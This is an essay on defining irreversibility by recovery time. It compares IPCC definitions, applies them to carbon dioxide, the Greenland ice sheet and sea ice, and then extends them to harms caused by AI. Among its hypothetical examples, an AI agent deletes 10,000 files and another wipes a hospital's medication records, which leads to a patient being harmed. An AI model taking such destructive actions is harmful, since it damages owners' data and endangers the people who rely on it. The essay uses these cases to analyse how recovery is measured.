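# Defining irreversibility by recovery time, from climate science to AI

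## What the IPCC definition says

In climate science, a changed state counts as irreversible if the system would take very long to recover from it unaided, even if the state would not last forever. This usage comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Its main reviews are the assessment reports, each of which has a glossary. The physical-science volumes of the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5, 2013) and the Sixth (AR6, 2021) both define irreversibility by recovery time, but they compare that time with different things.

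Physicists used the term "irreversibility" first, and they use it more strictly than the IPCC does. It entered science through thermodynamics in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024), a literature review by philosophers and environmental scientists. Complete reversibility is an axiom of Newtonian mechanics, but no real process is completely reversible. Stirring a cup of coffee is therefore as irreversible as the extinction of a species in this strict sense, which doesn't help people decide which changes to worry about. A definition based on recovery time does help, because it distinguishes changes that take a season to recover from and those that take ten thousand years.

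### The words, one at a time

The IPCC's *Annex III Glossary* (2018 online copy of a 2013 text) gives the AR5 definition, and its *Annex VII Glossary* (2021) gives the AR6 definition. Both begin by defining "a perturbed state of a dynamical system" as irreversible "on a given timescale" if recovery through natural processes takes too long.

A *dynamical system* is anything whose current condition, together with outside influences, shapes its condition a moment later. Lakes, ice sheets and cod populations are all examples. Ecologists often draw such a system as a ball in a landscape of hollows. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a large push may move it into the next hollow, where it stays.

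The *perturbed state* is the condition the system is in once a disturbance has moved it away from its baseline, which is the condition it would have to return to. The IPCC applies the label "irreversible" to this state. Buhr and colleagues found that researchers in general use the label more loosely, applying it also to changes, the effects of changes and points along the way. The IPCC's usage is convenient for measurement because a state such as a burnt hillside has a recovery time, while an event such as a forest fire does not.

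*Natural processes* are those that would bring the system back without anyone setting out to repair it, such as snow rebuilding a glacier or seeds blowing onto cleared land. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* (2022), the online copy of the glossary to a 2019 special report on the oceans and the frozen regions, defines negative emissions as the removal of greenhouse gases "by deliberate human activities", over and above what the natural carbon cycle would remove. A machine that pulls carbon dioxide out of the air therefore does not count towards natural recovery. Natural recovery is much harder to distinguish from deliberate repair when people are part of the system that has changed. AR6 has a separate term, "human system", for any system in which human organisations and institutions play a major role, including technological systems. Anyone who applies the definition to AI has to decide what "natural"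 recovery means in such a system, which is far from obvious.

*Recovery* is return to the baseline, but the entries do not state how close to the baseline is close enough. This matters for a gas such as CFC-11, once common in refrigerators, which the IPCC uses elsewhere in the AR6 glossary as a simple case of a gas whose rate of removal is proportional to the amount present. A surplus of such a gas decays exponentially. About 37% of the surplus remains after one response time (the time constant of the decay) and about 5% after three, and in theory it never reaches zero. Defining recovery as 63% of the way back to the baseline therefore gives a recovery time one third as long as defining it as 95%, even though the decay rate is the same.

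A *timescale* is a rough length of time, such as decades or centuries, rather than an exact figure like 137 years. Under the definition, a state is irreversible only "on a given timescale", so the same state can be irreversible over decades but reversible over millennia.

### Two comparisons

AR5 defines irreversibility by comparing the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the perturbed state. AR6 instead compares the recovery time with the "time scale of interest", meaning the period that matters to whoever is asking. The table shows the AR6 wording alongside that of three earlier glossaries, including the IPCC's *Annex II Glossary* (2018), which belongs to the AR5 Synthesis Report of 2014.

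| Glossary | How much longer recovery must take | Longer than what | Timescale named |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, AR5 physical science (2013) | "significantly longer" | "the time it takes for the system to reach this perturbed state" | "centennial to millennial" |
| IPCC, AR5 Synthesis Report (2014) | "substantially longer" | same as 2013 | "centennial to millennial" |
| IPCC, oceans and frozen regions (2019) | "significantly longer" | same as 2013 | "hundreds to thousands of years" |
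| IPCC, AR6 physical science (2021) | "substantially longer" | "the time scale of interest" | none |

AR5 uses both "substantially" and "significantly", in different volumes. Buhr and colleagues quote the 2014 version, with "substantially". The World (2014), a news programme that covered the question after a draft UN report warning of irreversible impacts leaked, quoted "significantly". The difference matters little, except that a reader with statistical training may mistake "significantly" for a claim about statistical significance.

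Three symbols make the difference between the tests plain. Let *C* be the time to cause, that is, how long the disturbance took to bring about the perturbed state. Let *R* be the recovery time, how long the system takes to return to its baseline under stated assumptions about who or what helps it; in the IPCC's own use, natural processes alone. Let *H* be the horizon, the timescale of interest. With ≫ for "much greater than", the tests are:

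- AR5 test: the state is irreversible if *R* ≫ *C*.
- AR6 test: the state is irreversible if *R* ≫ *H*.

The IPCC does not specify a ratio for "much greater" in any of the four glossaries. If *R* is 30 years and *H* is 20, two careful people can accept both numbers and still disagree about whether the change is irreversible. The ratio (*R*/*C* or *R*/*H*) is therefore worth reporting next to the label, so that readers who use a different threshold can redo the classification.

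Two invented cases show that the AR5 and AR6 tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a storm flattens a wood in a day and the wood takes 80 years to grow back. *R*/*C* is about 29,000, so the damage is irreversible by the AR5 test. For a forester planning over 500 years, *R*/*H* is 0.16, so the damage is reversible by the AR6 test. Now suppose a lake turns salty over 400 years and would take another 400 to become fresh again. *R*/*C* is 1, so the change is not irreversible by the AR5 test. For a town that plans 40 years ahead, *R*/*H* is 10, so the change is irreversible by the AR6 test.

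The verdicts differ whenever *R* is much longer than only one of *C* and *H*. This happens most easily when damage is done fast, because almost any recovery time passes the AR5 test when *C* is very small. That will matter for AI, where some disturbances take seconds.

The tests also differ more fundamentally in whether the result depends on the observer. Both quantities in the AR5 test describe the system and its history, so two observers with the same facts should reach the same verdict. In the AR6 test, one of the quantities depends on the observer, so a government and a geologist can agree on every measurement of a coastline and still correctly classify it in opposite ways.

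The AR6 wording fixes an oddity in AR5. AR5 defines irreversibility "on a given timescale" but leaves that timescale out of the comparison. It returns to the timescale only in a closing remark, which says that the timescale of interest is centennial to millennial but doesn't explain what the remark is for. The remark may have been meant as a filter, so that a flattened forest that grows back within a century wouldn't count as irreversible. The 2019 wording fits this guess, since it expressly applies the range to the recovery time. AR6 includes the timescale in the comparison but drops the centennial-to-millennial range, so each user has to supply a figure.

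The change came late, after the second-order draft of the IPCC's AR6 *Glossary*, which still had the AR5 comparison and its remark about centuries and millennia. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a climate scientist and one of the coordinating editors of the finished glossary, objected in the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* that it was hard to track which definitions had changed since AR5, and why. The reply was that the glossary was outside that round of review, but that the editors had considered her comment. The final entry on irreversibility does not explain the new comparison.

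The old wording is still available. The IPCC refers readers of the AR6 Synthesis Report to its online *Glossary* for a harmonised set of definitions, and the *Glossary* also gives the terms from earlier reports, including AR5. "The IPCC definition" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the report.

### How researchers use the word

The IPCC is unusually careful with the term. Buhr and colleagues examined what natural scientists mean by "irreversible" and "reversible" when they write about human-caused environmental change. They registered their method in advance and searched three databases (Web of Science, Scopus and GreenFILE) in January and September 2023. Removing duplicates left 14,705 records. The team sorted these with the help of software that learns from reviewers' decisions, and screened 4,905 by hand, stopping when the software indicated that further screening would add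 little. That left 996 articles to check in full text.

Of the 996 articles, 267 did not use the terms at all and had passed the earlier stage mainly because they mentioned "tipping". Another 319 used the terms only in passing. Buhr and colleagues found what they call substantive use in 91 articles, published between 1997 and 2023, meaning that the concept plays a key role in the argument, the reason for doing the research or the description of the results.

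Of those 91 articles, 68 (74.7%) gave no explicit definition. This finding is stronger than it would be for the whole set, because the word matters to the argument in these papers. Some of the omissions are surely harmless because, as the reviewers acknowledge, specialists may share an unwritten understanding of the term. A paper without a definition can still name a period, and 54.9% of the 91 tied their claims to decades, centuries or millennia. A further 18.7% were unclear about time or used vague phrases such as "on human timescales". Anyone from another field who borrows a result from one of these vaguer papers cannot tell what *H* was.

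The review's figures cover only part of the literature. It left out books and did not search for near-synonyms such as "irretrievable". It also excluded research that treats societies and ecosystems as one joined system, and work focused on human well-being. These last two exclusions matter most for AI. The review is good evidence that natural scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined, but it is no evidence about how people use the word for changes in institutions, markets or software.

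Buhr and colleagues distinguish two senses of "irreversible". In the *relative* sense, a change is irreversible on some scale, usually one that people care about, but may well reverse beyond it. In the *categorical* sense, it cannot be reversed on any scale. Extinction is the standard example. They also list total collapse and heavy water pollution, but the pollution example is doubtful because a polluted lake may clear after a few centuries or an expensive clean-up. They note that promoters of "de-extinction" technologies challenge even the example of extinction.

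Both IPCC tests are relative. A categorical loss can be written as *R* = ∞, which passes either test whatever the values of *C* and *H*. But the comparison then adds nothing, because the infinity is not based on any measurement of recovery and changing the horizon could not alter the result. It is more honest to record that no recovery time exists and to argue for that directly. Everyday usage blurs the relative and categorical senses of irreversibility, and so at times does the IPCC. As the reviewers point out, the AR6 Synthesis Report uses "irreversible changes and losses" to cover both the extinction of species and the retreat of glaciers, although a glacier can grow back.

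Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Among the 319 articles that used the terms only in passing, 65.3% did not specify them at all, and 38.1% contained a warning. A warning that does not state a timescale is hard to check, and hard to withdraw if it proves wrong.

### What a user has to choose

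People who assess AI have the same trouble with the word "irreversible", and they have a wider range of cases to cover. Someone may use it for an AI agent wiping a database that the owner restores from a backup the same afternoon, and would also use it for human extinction. Some laws and company rules attach duties to the word, so using it loosely can cost money or leave a serious harm without a response.

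Defining irreversibility by recovery time helps two assessors who disagree find out whether they differ over the facts of recovery (*R*) or over how far ahead to look (*H*), which is a quite different kind of disagreement. The definition also allows for degrees. An *R*/*H* of 3 and an *R*/*H* of 3,000 both count as irreversible, but they hardly call for the same response.

The borrowing has no authority behind it, however. The IPCC's lead authors state that they define their terms "in the context of this report", and their subject was the climate. Whether the definition survives the move depends on whether a user can make four choices without emptying it of content:

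1. What has changed, and what would count as recovery? This fixes the perturbed state and the baseline, and until both are settled *R* measures nothing in particular.
2. Which timescale is recovery to be set against? The user has to pick *C* or *H*, and with *H* also a length and a reason for it.
3. Whose efforts count towards recovery? The IPCC admits natural processes only. For a database, a market or a law, an assessor may have to admit some human repair and say how much.
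4. How long would recovery take? This is the estimate of *R* itself, under the assumptions made in the other three answers.

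## How the definition works for warming and ice loss

The IPCC wrote its definition for systems like the atmosphere and the ice sheets, and it works well for them. Carbon dioxide is the best place to start because many of the other recovery times depend on it, and it is easy to pick the wrong figure for how long it lasts.

### Two lifetimes for one gas

The IPCC gives two lifetimes for carbon dioxide. Its *turnover time*, the mass of the gas in the air divided by the rate at which it leaves, is about 4 years. Its *adjustment time*, the time a surplus takes to disappear, has no single value. Of a pulse emitted today, 15 to 40% will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years and 10 to 25% for about ten thousand years. What is left after that will take several hundred thousand years to disappear.

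Both figures are correct. Plants and the surface of the ocean absorb carbon dioxide quickly, but they return a large part of it within a few years. The exchange is like two tanks joined by pumps that push water in both directions. If someone pours a bucket of red water into one tank, the pumps soon carry much of the red water away and bring clear water back. Turnover time measures how quickly this happens. The water level in that tank falls only until the two tanks have shared the extra water, and adjustment time measures how long that takes.

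Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the air, not on which molecules are there, so *R* has to come from the adjustment time. An assessor who used the turnover time would put *R* at 4 years and call the change reversible on almost any horizon. CFC-11 has the same turnover and adjustment times, so this mistake is impossible there, because chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy the gas and nothing puts it back.

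Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, calculated how much of the surplus remains after a thousand years. While emissions are rising, about 50% of emitted carbon stays in the air. If emissions then stop, the deep ocean keeps absorbing carbon, but slowly, and less readily as the water becomes more acidic. After a thousand years, about 20% of the emitted carbon is still in the air, so the surplus is 20/50, or 40%, of what it was at the peak. If the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million (ppm), compared with 280 ppm before industry, the surplus would shrink from 520 ppm to about 208 ppm, leaving a total concentration of nearly 500 ppm.

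How close to the baseline counts as recovery matters more here than it did for CFC-11, where requiring 95% recovery instead of 63% tripled *R*. Over most of the IPCC's range, 63% of a carbon dioxide pulse is gone within a thousand years, but 95% takes more than ten thousand, so the stricter standard makes *R* over ten times as long.

### Why the warming stays

Solomon and colleagues found that the temperature barely falls even as carbon dioxide declines. In their test cases, emissions grew by 2% a year until the carbon dioxide concentration peaked at between 450 and 1,200 ppm, and then stopped at once. Global temperature stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped until the year 3000.

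The ocean keeps the surface from cooling much after emissions stop. While carbon dioxide is building up, deep water absorbs heat, so the surface has warmed only 50–60% of the way to the temperature it would eventually reach at that concentration. Once emissions stop, *radiative forcing* (the extra heat that the gas traps) declines, which tends to cool the surface. But the deep ocean is now warmer and draws less heat down, so the surface also tends to warm. The two effects nearly cancel because both depend on the same slow mixing of deep water and so run at similar speeds.

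Because of this cancellation, the temperature in the 800 ppm case hardly changes in the thousand years after emissions stop, although 60% of the surplus carbon dioxide leaves the air. The model that Solomon and colleagues used for illustration warms by 3.2 °C in the long run for each doubling of carbon dioxide. At 800 ppm the long-run warming would be about 4.8 °C, but the surface has warmed by only about 2.4–2.9 °C when emissions stop. A thousand years later the concentration has fallen to about 500 ppm, for which the long-run warming is 2.7 °C, and the surface has nearly reached that level.

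Later work supports the result for the first decades. The IPCC compared 20 models in which emissions stopped after people had released 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the average change in temperature was −0.08 °C, with a range from −0.34 to +0.28 °C, and the IPCC had low confidence in whether temperature would rise or fall. The evidence for the full millennium comes from simpler models, though Solomon and colleagues report that a range of them gave similar results.

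Both tests can now be applied with numbers.<br>

Suppose emissions stop in 2065, 300 years after that model's 1765 baseline. Then *C* is 300 years and *R* is more than 1,000 years, so *R*/*C* is above 3.3 and the warming is irreversible by the AR5 test. The true ratio may be far higher, because the calculation stops at 1,000 years. For a government that plans 50 years ahead, *R*/*H* is above 20, so the warming is also irreversible by the AR6 test, and by a wider margin.

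Solomon and colleagues counted a change as irreversible if it lasted beyond the year 3000, excluding any "geo-engineering" that might remove the gas or cool the planet. Their definition is a good example because it specifies both *H*, at roughly a thousand years, and whose efforts count. It is looser than the AR6 test in one respect, because it requires *R* to exceed *H* by any amount, whereas AR6 requires a large margin. With the same horizon, a change lasting 1,100 years would be irreversible under their definition but not under the IPCC's.

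How long other changes last depends on how long the temperature takes to recover. Rainfall responds to warming quickly, so it stays altered for as long as the warming does. Solomon and colleagues estimated that a peak near 600 ppm would cut dry-season rainfall by about 13–16% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. During the American "dust bowl", rainfall dropped by about 10% for only a decade or two. Sea level keeps rising after emissions stop, as heat moves deeper into the ocean, so it has not begun to recover when the measurement of *R* starts.

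### Why lost ice is hard to regrow

Even after the temperature slowly returns to its earlier level, an ice sheet may not recover at all. This is because of hysteresis, which means that a system does not retrace its path when the disturbance shrinks back to what it was.

In Greenland, hysteresis comes largely from the height of the ice. Air is colder higher up, by about 6.5 °C per kilometre in the model described below. When warming melts the ice, it thins and its surface sinks into warmer air. A loss of 300 metres exposes the surface to air about 2 °C warmer, even if the climate has stopped changing. That causes more melting, which lowers the surface further. Bare ground and wet snow are also darker than fresh snow, so they absorb more sunlight. Beyond some threshold, these feedbacks keep the ice shrinking without any further warming.

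Cooling the climate back to the temperature at which the collapse began would not bring the ice sheet back. The old ice sheet could survive at that temperature because its top was high and cold. The ground it stood on is lower and warmer, so too much of the winter's snow melts each summer for ice to build up. New ice can spread only once the climate is cool enough for snow to last at low altitude, which takes more cooling than the warming that set off the loss. Regrowth is also slow, because ice can melt or break off into the sea much faster than snowfall can replace it.

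Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet from the Last Glacial Maximum*, joined an ice-sheet model to a regional atmosphere model. They warmed an ice-age Greenland by 16 °C and, in separate runs, cooled a nearly ice-free Greenland by the same amount. The slowest runs covered 1.6 million years each so that the ice could keep up with the temperature. They also held the temperature steady at many points, for at least 80,000 years each time, to see where the ice would settle.

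As temperatures rose in the model, the ice sheet collapsed when summers in the region were between 1.2 and 1.8 °C warmer than the 1958–2001 average, which Gutiérrez-González and colleagues equate with 1.5–2 °C of global warming. When temperatures fell again, the north of Greenland stayed bare until summers were back to the 1958–2001 average. At +1.2 °C the model had two stable ice sheets, of 2.99 million and 1.82 million cubic kilometres. Which of them Greenland would have depends on its history.

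Even with summer temperatures back at the 1958–2001 average, the regrown ice sheet was smaller than today's by the equivalent of 1.4 metres of sea level. Melting all of Greenland's ice would raise sea level by more than seven metres, according to Science Norway's *How much heat can the Greenland ice sheet really handle?*, so about four fifths of the ice returns in this model. An assessor can give a finite *R* at that temperature if four fifths counts as recovery, but not if recovery requires the full volume, because waiting longer would not bring the rest back.

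Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) takes the stricter view. It describes ice sheets as "technically reversible", but only if global temperatures are below pre-industrial levels, and over much longer periods than the current losses are taking. A colder climate would rebuild the ice, so the loss is not categorical like extinction, but an *R* for Greenland is incomplete without a temperature.

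None of this work gives a single regrowth time. Gutiérrez-González and colleagues write of thousands of years, and the IPCC rates the loss as irreversible for millennia. This example assumes, for illustration, an *R* of 20,000 years in a climate cold enough for full regrowth. Science Norway reports that the ice could take several tens of thousands of years to melt if warming stays just above the threshold. If *C* is 30,000 years, *R*/*C* is about 0.7, and the loss of Greenland's ice is not irreversible by the AR5 test. If much stronger warming melts the same ice in 3,000 years, *R*/*C* is nearly 7 and the loss is irreversible, although the island ends up equally bare in both cases. By the AR6 test with a horizon of 100 years, *R*/*H* is 200 and the loss is irreversible at either melting speed. The AR6 result is surely more useful for deciding whether to let the ice melt.

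### What overshoot changes

Even with hysteresis, passing the temperature threshold does not immediately commit the ice to collapse, according to modelling of *overshoot*, in which the temperature passes a limit and later comes back down. Nils Bochow of the Arctic University of Norway, who led one such study, described the ice sheet to WEKU (2023), an American public radio station, as "more resilient than we thought". It could avoid full collapse if temperatures came back down fairly quickly. Collapse within a few thousand years became almost unavoidable if temperatures went far above 2 °C after 2100, or stayed even slightly above it for more than a few hundred years.

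Delhasse, Kittel and Beckmann (2025), in *Exploring the Greenland Ice Sheet’s response to future atmospheric warming-threshold scenarios*, looked at the next 200 years in finer detail, with warming of between 0.6 and 5.8 °C since pre-industrial times, and included cases in which the climate returned to present conditions. They found a critical threshold at +2.3 °C, and they too saw potential for recovery if people lowered the temperature quickly. Regrowth takes much longer than two centuries, so their runs are better evidence that early cooling can halt the loss than that it can restore the ice.

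Whether the Greenland ice sheet can recover from a temperature overshoot depends on how much ice it has lost by the time the cooling arrives. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* puts the critical point at 70–83% of the pre-industrial volume, a loss equivalent to very roughly 1.2 to 2.1 metres of sea-level rise. Below that point, the ice sheet will shrink to a smaller stable state even if the temperature returns to pre-industrial levels. Above it, the ice sheet may still be able to recover even if Greenland is already too warm for its ice to last.

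The perturbed state to classify is the volume of ice at a given date, along with the temperature expected afterwards. Passing 2 °C is the disturbance, and it doesn't by itself mean that the ice has reached an irreversible state. Treating it that way could lead people to give up on cooling while cooling would still work.

Researchers also disagree about the temperature threshold. Delhasse and colleagues cite ranges of 1.5–2.3 °C and 1.5–3.0 °C, and one estimate of 3.4 °C. The difference matters a lot for setting a climate target, but once Greenland has lost its ice, it has little effect on whether the loss counts as irreversible, because recovery would take thousands of years whichever estimate is right.

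### Sea ice and the meaning of "reversed"

Arctic summer sea ice is the standard contrast to Greenland's ice sheet. The IPCC expects it to disappear if warming continues, but it has no threshold like Greenland's. It floats at sea level, so it has no height to lose, and new ice forms every winter. Its area follows the global temperature, shrinking with warming and recovering with cooling.

The IPCC assessed fifteen parts of the climate system for abrupt change and for irreversibility. The table gives eight of them.

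| Part of the climate system | Could it change abruptly? | If the forcing goes back down |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic summer sea ice | No | Reversible within years to decades |
| Global monsoon | Yes, if the Atlantic circulation collapses | Reversible within years to decades |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Yes | Reversible within centuries |
| Permafrost carbon | Yes | Irreversible for centuries |
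| Global sea level | Yes | Irreversible for centuries |
| West Antarctic ice sheet and shelves | Yes | Irreversible for decades to millennia |
| Greenland ice sheet | No | Irreversible for millennia |
| Antarctic sea ice | Yes (low confidence) | Unknown |

Abruptness is a poor guide to irreversibility. The monsoon could change suddenly and recover within decades, while Greenland's ice would disappear gradually and not recover for millennia. Some entries are also more useful for planning than others. Someone planning a century ahead can treat a change listed as "irreversible for millennia" as permanent, but the entry for West Antarctica, "decades to millennia", is too broad to show whether the ice would recover in that time.

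In an overshoot scenario that the IPCC examined, sea ice largely recovers by 2100 but sea level does not. Carbon dioxide peaks at 571 ppm in 2062 and falls to 497 ppm by 2100, about its level in 2040. The IPCC compared the two periods with equal carbon dioxide, before and after the peak. September sea ice covered 0.32 million square kilometres less in the later period, but the standard deviation across models was 0.53 million, so the difference may not be real. Sea level was 12 centimetres higher from the expansion of warm water alone, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 centimetres.

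If summer sea ice takes 80 years to disappear and 20 to return, *R*/*C* is 0.25. For a government looking 100 years ahead, *R*/*H* is 0.2, so the loss is reversible by both tests. A shipping company with a five-year plan would get an *R*/*H* of 4 and might reasonably call the loss irreversible for its own purposes.

However, the 20 years start when the temperature begins to fall, and it does not fall much when emissions stop. According to the IPCC, lowering it requires people to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. In the overshoot scenario, they are removing a net 20 billion tonnes a year by 2100. The glossary's phrase "natural processes" seems to exclude this kind of deliberate repair. If nobody removes any carbon dioxide, the warming lasts a thousand years or more, and the loss of summer ice presumably does too.

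The same loss of sea ice can have an *R* of 20 years or of more than 1,000, depending on whether the forcing has gone back down or people have only stopped adding to it. Solomon and colleagues assumed that emissions stop, while the IPCC assumed in its table that the forcing reverses. Both assumptions are reasonable, but an assessor who uses the *R* from one case for the other will be wrong by a factor of fifty.

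### Why the numbers could settle it

Climate scientists could reach these verdicts because each case had a baseline and a variable they could measure, whether in parts per million, cubic kilometres of ice or square kilometres of sea. The baselines differ (1765 for Solomon and colleagues, 1958–2001 for Gutiérrez-González and colleagues), but all are stated, so a reader can convert one to another.

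Researchers also knew which processes would drive recovery. Ocean mixing removes carbon dioxide, snowfall rebuilds ice sheets and winter cold refreezes the sea, and researchers can estimate the rate of each. When such processes are poorly understood, a variable and a baseline are not enough to produce an *R*. The area of Antarctic sea ice, for example, is as measurable as that of Arctic sea ice, but the IPCC has low confidence in the model projections for it and lists its reversibility as "unknown".

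The estimates also did not need to be precise. A planner with a 100-year horizon would get the same answer even if *R* for Greenland were wrong by a factor of ten. A case with an *R*/*H* near 2 would need much more precise estimates.

Finally, the recovery time did not depend on anyone's choices once the researchers had fixed the path of emissions and temperature. People decide how much carbon dioxide to emit or remove, which is why the conclusion about sea ice needed its assumption stated. But snow will fall on Greenland at the same rate whether or not people want the ice back, and whether glaciologists announce a recovery time of two thousand years or twenty thousand.

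## Stating what has changed and what would count as recovery

Climate scientists had a variable and a baseline to work with, but claims about AI often have neither. An assessor can't classify the claim that AI has "irreversibly damaged trust in the news" without a system (say, adults in Norway), a variable (the share who tell a yearly survey that they trust the public broadcaster) and a baseline (the share in 2022). The perturbed state is then a change in that share, and recovery would be a return to the 2022 level.

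Natural scientists usually make clear which system they mean. Buhr and colleagues found that 87.9% of the 91 articles they analysed identified the area or ecosystem. The system affected by an AI-caused change is harder to define than a lake, because one event may affect a computer, the people who rely on it and people who have never heard of it.

### Recovering a state without retracing the path

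*Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Uffink, 2018) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "reversible" in physics. Philosophers of science usually call a process reversible if the theory also allows it to run backwards, with every step undone in the opposite order. Max Planck called a process reversible if there is any way to return the system to its initial state. Uffink suggests the name "irrecoverability" for cases where no such way exists. The physicist Percy Bridgman drew the same distinction in 1941, writing that "it is the recovery of the original situation that is important", and not the detailed reversal of the steps.

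The IPCC's definition of irreversibility depends only on how long a system takes to recover, so a system with hysteresis can still recover by a different path. Likewise, if an AI agent deletes 10,000 files in an hour, technicians would copy them all from a backup rather than restore them one at a time in reverse order. If recovery required retracing the path, nearly every AI-caused change would be irreversible, for a reason that doesn't matter to the owner of the files.

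In another respect, Planck's standard is very strict, because it requires the complete recovery of the surroundings as well as the system. Uffink writes a change as a move from (*s*₁, *Z*₁) to (*s*₂, *Z*₂), where *s* is the state of the system and *Z* is the state of everything it interacted with. The change is reversible only if some process leads from the second pair back to the first. Copying the files from a backup restores *s* but not *Z*, because the technicians have lost an afternoon and a customer may have missed a deadline.

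Almost nothing that happens in an office would be reversible by that standard, so an assessor can't require all of *Z* to recover. But the assessor should still choose which parts of *Z* have to recover, because *Z* includes the people.

Planck also required the recovery process to be available in the actual world, not just permitted by theory. The same rule is sensible for AI. If an archive is lost and no copy survives, it is unrecoverable, even though the laws of physics allow someone to type the same words again by chance.

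### Which state to return to

Climate scientists do not agree on a single baseline. In many experiments, the baseline is the climate at the start. Modellers raise carbon dioxide, bring it back to its earlier level and check whether the climate also returns. *Emit now, mitigate later?* (Schwinger, Asaadi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the climate that would have existed at the same date without an overshoot.

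Schwinger and colleagues ran a reference simulation with emissions of 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon over 100 years and none afterwards. Six other simulations add 250, 500 or 1,000 billion tonnes and later remove the excess, so all seven end with the same total. By the year 400, the reference world is 1.70 °C warmer than before industry, and the world after one of the smallest overshoots is 1.80 °C warmer. The researchers count that as a return, because the gap of 0.10 °C is within the model's natural variation of about 0.16 °C either way. Measured against the pre-industrial climate, the same world is still 1.8 °C too warm, because that comparison includes the lasting effect of all the emissions, not only the overshoot.

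They also had to decide how close counted as recovery. Using natural variation as the tolerance produced some odd results. Carbon dioxide varies by only about 1 ppm in the model, so a gap of 2.7 ppm after another small overshoot counted as irreversible, although it was less than 2% of the total rise. The temperature gap that counted as reversible was proportionally larger, at about 6% of the warming.

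Comparing a difference with natural variation shows whether it is detectable, but not whether it matters. This problem would be worse with surveys about AI, because the margin of error depends on how many people are polled. A poll of 200 people has a margin of about 7 percentage points, so an assessor who used that margin as the tolerance could declare a 5-point loss of trust "recovered" on the day it happened. A poll of 20,000 people, with a margin of about 0.7 points, would show that trust had not recovered. An assessor can set a better tolerance by asking how large a difference would affect anyone, and then find data precise enough to detect it.

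Whether a system has recovered can also depend on which variable is measured. After the largest of the short overshoots, permafrost had recovered in area, covering as much land as in the reference simulation, but it had lost 49 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 27 billion in the reference. Whether a labour market has recovered likewise depends on the variable chosen.

### Working again, or exactly as before

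For AI, an assessor must also choose between exact restoration and functional equivalence. Exact restoration means the system matches its former condition in every detail, as when a restored database matches its backup byte for byte. Functional equivalence means the system does what it used to do, even if it is different inside. For example, if a library loses its catalogue and staff rebuild it from the shelves, the new entries will differ from the old ones, but readers can find their books again.

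Functional equivalence is usually the more sensible standard for machines and organisations. A company can recover from an AI-caused failure without rehiring the same people, for example. However, most things have more than one function. If an AI system replaces a newspaper's archive with accurate summaries, a reader who wants to know who won an election in 1974 loses nothing, but a historian studying how the paper reported the election loses the evidence. An assessor who uses this standard should therefore list the functions that have to return and who depends on each.

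Some things have no functional equivalent, because people value the particular thing and not only what it does. A person is the obvious case.

Suppose an AI agent in a hospital deletes the medication records at noon, and technicians restore them from a backup by five o'clock. In the meantime, a nurse who can't see that a patient is allergic to penicillin gives her the drug, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. *R* is five hours for the computer system, so that change is reversible on any horizon a hospital would use. The patient's brain damage has no recovery time, so her loss is categorical.

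The assessor should record both verdicts, each with its own system and variable, because neither cancels the other and averaging them would make no sense. In Planck's terms, the hospital restored *s*, but the patient was in *Z*. An incident report that covers only the computer can be accurate and still omit the worst outcome, which was the harm to the patient.

### When the old state would not have lasted

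Sometimes the old state is the wrong comparison because the world would have changed anyway. Suppose a town has 1,000 clerical jobs in 2025 and 600 by 2030, after local firms have adopted AI. Older software and retirements would have reduced the number to 850 even without AI, so AI accounts for 250 of the 400 lost jobs. By 2040 the town has 700 clerical jobs, the same number it would have had without AI. It has recovered relative to the path it would have followed without AI, even though it still has 300 fewer clerical jobs than in 2025.

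This second kind of baseline is called *counterfactual*, and Schwinger and colleagues' reference simulation is an example. The counterfactual is the better baseline for judging the AI system's effect if the variable was already changing noticeably before the system arrived. The difference from 2025 is still worth reporting, because people in the town remember how things were then.

However, nobody can observe a counterfactual. Climate modellers can run their model again without the overshoot, but an assessor can't rerun a town's history without AI. The assessor has to estimate what would have happened from earlier trends or from similar towns where firms did not adopt AI, and an interested party can bias that estimate. For example, a developer could claim that the town would have fallen to 600 jobs anyway, which would reduce the estimated effect to zero without restoring any jobs. Assessors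 should therefore present the evidence for the counterfactual alongside their verdict.

Counterfactual baselines also give absurd results for categorical losses. If an AI system's error kills a woman of 50 who would otherwise have lived to 90, then after 40 years she is dead in both the actual and the counterfactual world. A mechanical comparison would count her death as "recovered" with an *R* of 40 years. An assessor should check for categorical losses first and use a counterfactual only for changes that can be undone.

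### When the clock starts

Schwinger and colleagues measure recovery from the moment when all emissions, positive and negative, have ended. For AI, *R* would likewise start when the system stops causing the change. While a chatbot is still falsely telling people that a man is a fraudster, the disturbance continues. Measuring from the first false answer would combine the time the operator took to act with the time the damage takes to fade.

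Stopping the system does not remove what it has already produced. Articles it wrote may still turn up in searches, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air after emissions end. These articles are part of the perturbed state, so the time they keep circulating counts toward the recovery time.

The man may reasonably object that he has suffered since the first false answer. Schwinger and colleagues faced a similar problem in comparing short and long overshoots. They compared them in the same calendar year rather than the same number of years after emissions ended, which gave the climate 195 years to recover from the short overshoots and 95 from the long ones. They reasoned that removing carbon sooner gives the climate more time to recover, and that a comparison should show this advantage.

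For AI, it is simplest to report both periods, as in "eight months until the operator stopped the system, then an estimated three years". If nobody can stop the system, perhaps because thousands of people have private copies, the recovery period has no start date. The assessor should say so rather than give a recovery time that assumes a shutdown.

### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) comes close to applying the IPCC's idea to AI. It proposes a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, beyond which repairing harm after the event is no longer enough. (This is not a baseline in the sense used so far.) The paper defines harm as "effectively irreversible" if "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons".

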